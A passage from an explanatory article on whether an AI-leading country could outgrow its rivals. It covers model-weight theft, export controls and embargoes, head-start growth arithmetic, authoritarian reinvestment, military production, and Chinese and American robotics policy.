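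Theft would be quicker still, and Kokotajlo considers it "quite plausible" that China could steal the trained parameters of a leading American model. Security staff at AI companies have told him that Chinese spies have probably infiltrated the companies already. Companies could restrict who has access to the models, but he says they mostly choose not to because it would slow their research.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubts that copying would be fast enough, because leaks and spying happen at human speed. If AI let the leader make 100 years of ordinary progress in one year, a rival whose information was a year old would be 100 years behind. This objection is good if the rival steals one design at a time, but weaker if it steals the model itself, which could then produce new designs. Progress that fast also seems unlikely while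 the leader has few robots, since many inventions need physical experiments.

The leader in AI might help other countries catch up even if they stole nothing. Davidson points out that AI's cognitive labour is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. He expects American AI systems to tell workers in German factories, for example, how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they helped to build, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the German factories might keep most of the gains.

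The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose a lot of revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. The companies might instead buy the foreign factories or instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy the new technology. Davidson leaves open whether either would work.

### What each side could withhold

The country with better models could almost immediately block users in a rival country that relied on them. Binder notes that the American government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. Losing access would do much less damage if the rival had its own model that was nearly as good. Governments also can't take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

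An embargo on robots, motors or gears would work more slowly, because machines already delivered would keep running. But it could also last longer, since a country might need years to build its own suppliers. The AI leader would be most exposed early in its attempt to catch up in manufacturing, when it needed many parts and didn't yet make them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could pressure both sides by withholding chips or the machines that make them, although existing data centres could run for years without new chips.

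Davidson thinks a country with more than half the world's output could break off trade without losing its lead. In his example, an abrupt break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, leaving the leader as far ahead as before. It could also withdraw gradually, which he considers more plausible, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms. A country with the best AI but much less than half of world output would not have that option.

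### How much a head start is worth

Binder calculates that a two-year head start is worth four times the production if output doubles every year. This assumes that both countries start from the same level. If the leader starts T years earlier, output doubles every D years, and the rival's base is r times as large, then once both are growing:

Leader's output ÷ rival's output = 2<sup>T/D</sup> ÷ r

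If T is 2 and D is 1, a rival with four times the industrial base is level. The table shows how long a head start the United States would need to match China, depending on which measure of the base matters.

| Measure of the base | China's advantage | Head start needed if output doubles every year | Head start needed if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | 5 times | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
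| Industrial robots installed per year | 9 times | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| Humanoids shipped | at least 32 times | 5 years | 10 years |

None of these measures is ideal. A small arm that assembles phones counts as one robot, just like an arm that lifts car bodies. There are so few humanoids that a large lead in them may mean little. Machine tools, power stations and skilled workers probably matter more. The United States has the larger economy, with about 25% of world GDP, but that includes services such as restaurants and law firms, which can't easily switch to making robots.

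The required head start is shorter if American allies share their factories. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed just under 130,000 industrial robots in 2025. China installed 354,000, or 2.7 times as many, so on this measure the four countries would need a head start of about a year and a half instead of more than three years.

Binder's factor of four is also too high for the first few years after superhuman AI arrives. In his model, for example, electricity production at first takes about four years to double. A two-year head start would therefore multiply a country's production by only 1.4, and a rival that began with twice as much would still be well ahead. A note on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) says that Binder's analysis shows very fast growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely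 it is.

Growth could also speed up as an economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation:

Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

Here Y<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose k is 0.05, t is in years, and two economies start at 2 and 1. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times after nine. The country that is ahead when growth starts to accelerate therefore extends its lead. That could be the country with more factories, if both have capable AI by then.

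Davidson adds that this holds only for economies that don't trade. If the United States had 25% of world output and everyone else traded freely, the other 75% would outgrow it. He thinks the United States could still pass 50% through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would reach about 70%. But Britain had coal mines and ironworks at home, so its experience is a poor guide for a country whose lead is mainly in software.

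### Authoritarian governments

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in industrial growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, gives two reasons they might. Such governments may be able to make their countries save and reinvest more of what they produce, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. The paper warns that power could then shift away from democracies, perhaps decisively.

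In Binder's results, a fully automated economy that saved and reinvested nearly all its output would, after five years, produce four times as much as one that started with the same output but reinvested only half. Refusing to burn fossil fuels would slow growth by a similar amount.

However, Binder expects competition to push most countries to reinvest most of their output, whatever their form of government, and democracies have accepted severe limits on consumption during wars. An authoritarian government might also spend the extra savings badly. Planners have often struggled to find out what things cost to make and what people want. A listener suggested in a comment on the podcast that AI could solve much of the cost problem but might still struggle to learn people's preferences. Not knowing those preferences would do less harm in an economy that mostly built more factories than in one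 that tried to please consumers.

### Military power

Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, and would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers. A country with a small population could then have more firepower than a much larger one. But as long as people still did most physical work, the size of a country's workforce would limit how many weapons it could make.

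Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. In recent history, countries' output has doubled in roughly 30 years, which matches their figure. But much of that growth came from better technology, whereas Binder's automated economy can grow by building more of the same machines. Having twice as many of today's fighter jets would be a large advantage, but a different one from having jets that are 30 years more advanced.

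Outproducing a nuclear-armed rival would not stop it from retaliating, and the fear of falling behind could make war more likely before the leader had built many weapons. Kokotajlo expects governments to come to see a rival's rapid AI progress as a threat to their existence, much like a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme. If so, a country with the best AI but few factories would face several dangerous years before its AI lead gave it a larger arsenal.

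### Robotics policy

China's published plans are for much slower growth than this. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts robotics at the centre of industry and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Thousands of regional and industry plans have to follow it. But under the plan, humanoids would become commercial only towards 2030, and the Federation thinks AI will take five to ten years to become common in conventional industrial robots.

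The Federation expects China's robot market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, according to Popa. At those rates, annual installations would reach between 430,000 and 520,000 in 2029, more robots than the United States now has in total. This growth would also give China more experienced suppliers if demand suddenly rose.

American policy towards China has relied heavily on restricting China's access to advanced chips. The American robotics industry was still asking for a national strategy in mid-2026. The International Federation of Robotics' *US-Roboterindustrie wächst zweistellig* describes a proposal that A3, North America's largest automation trade association, has presented to lawmakers. The proposal includes a federal robotics office, a national commission, tax incentives, worker retraining, updated safety standards and a nationwide requirement to buy domestic robot technology.

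The requirement to buy domestic technology would help A3's members and might help the United States withstand an embargo. But if American robots cost more than imported ones, the requirement would slow automation in the factories it covered. Tax incentives for any robot, wherever its maker was based, would probably put more machines into American factories in the next few years, but would leave those factories more dependent on foreign parts.
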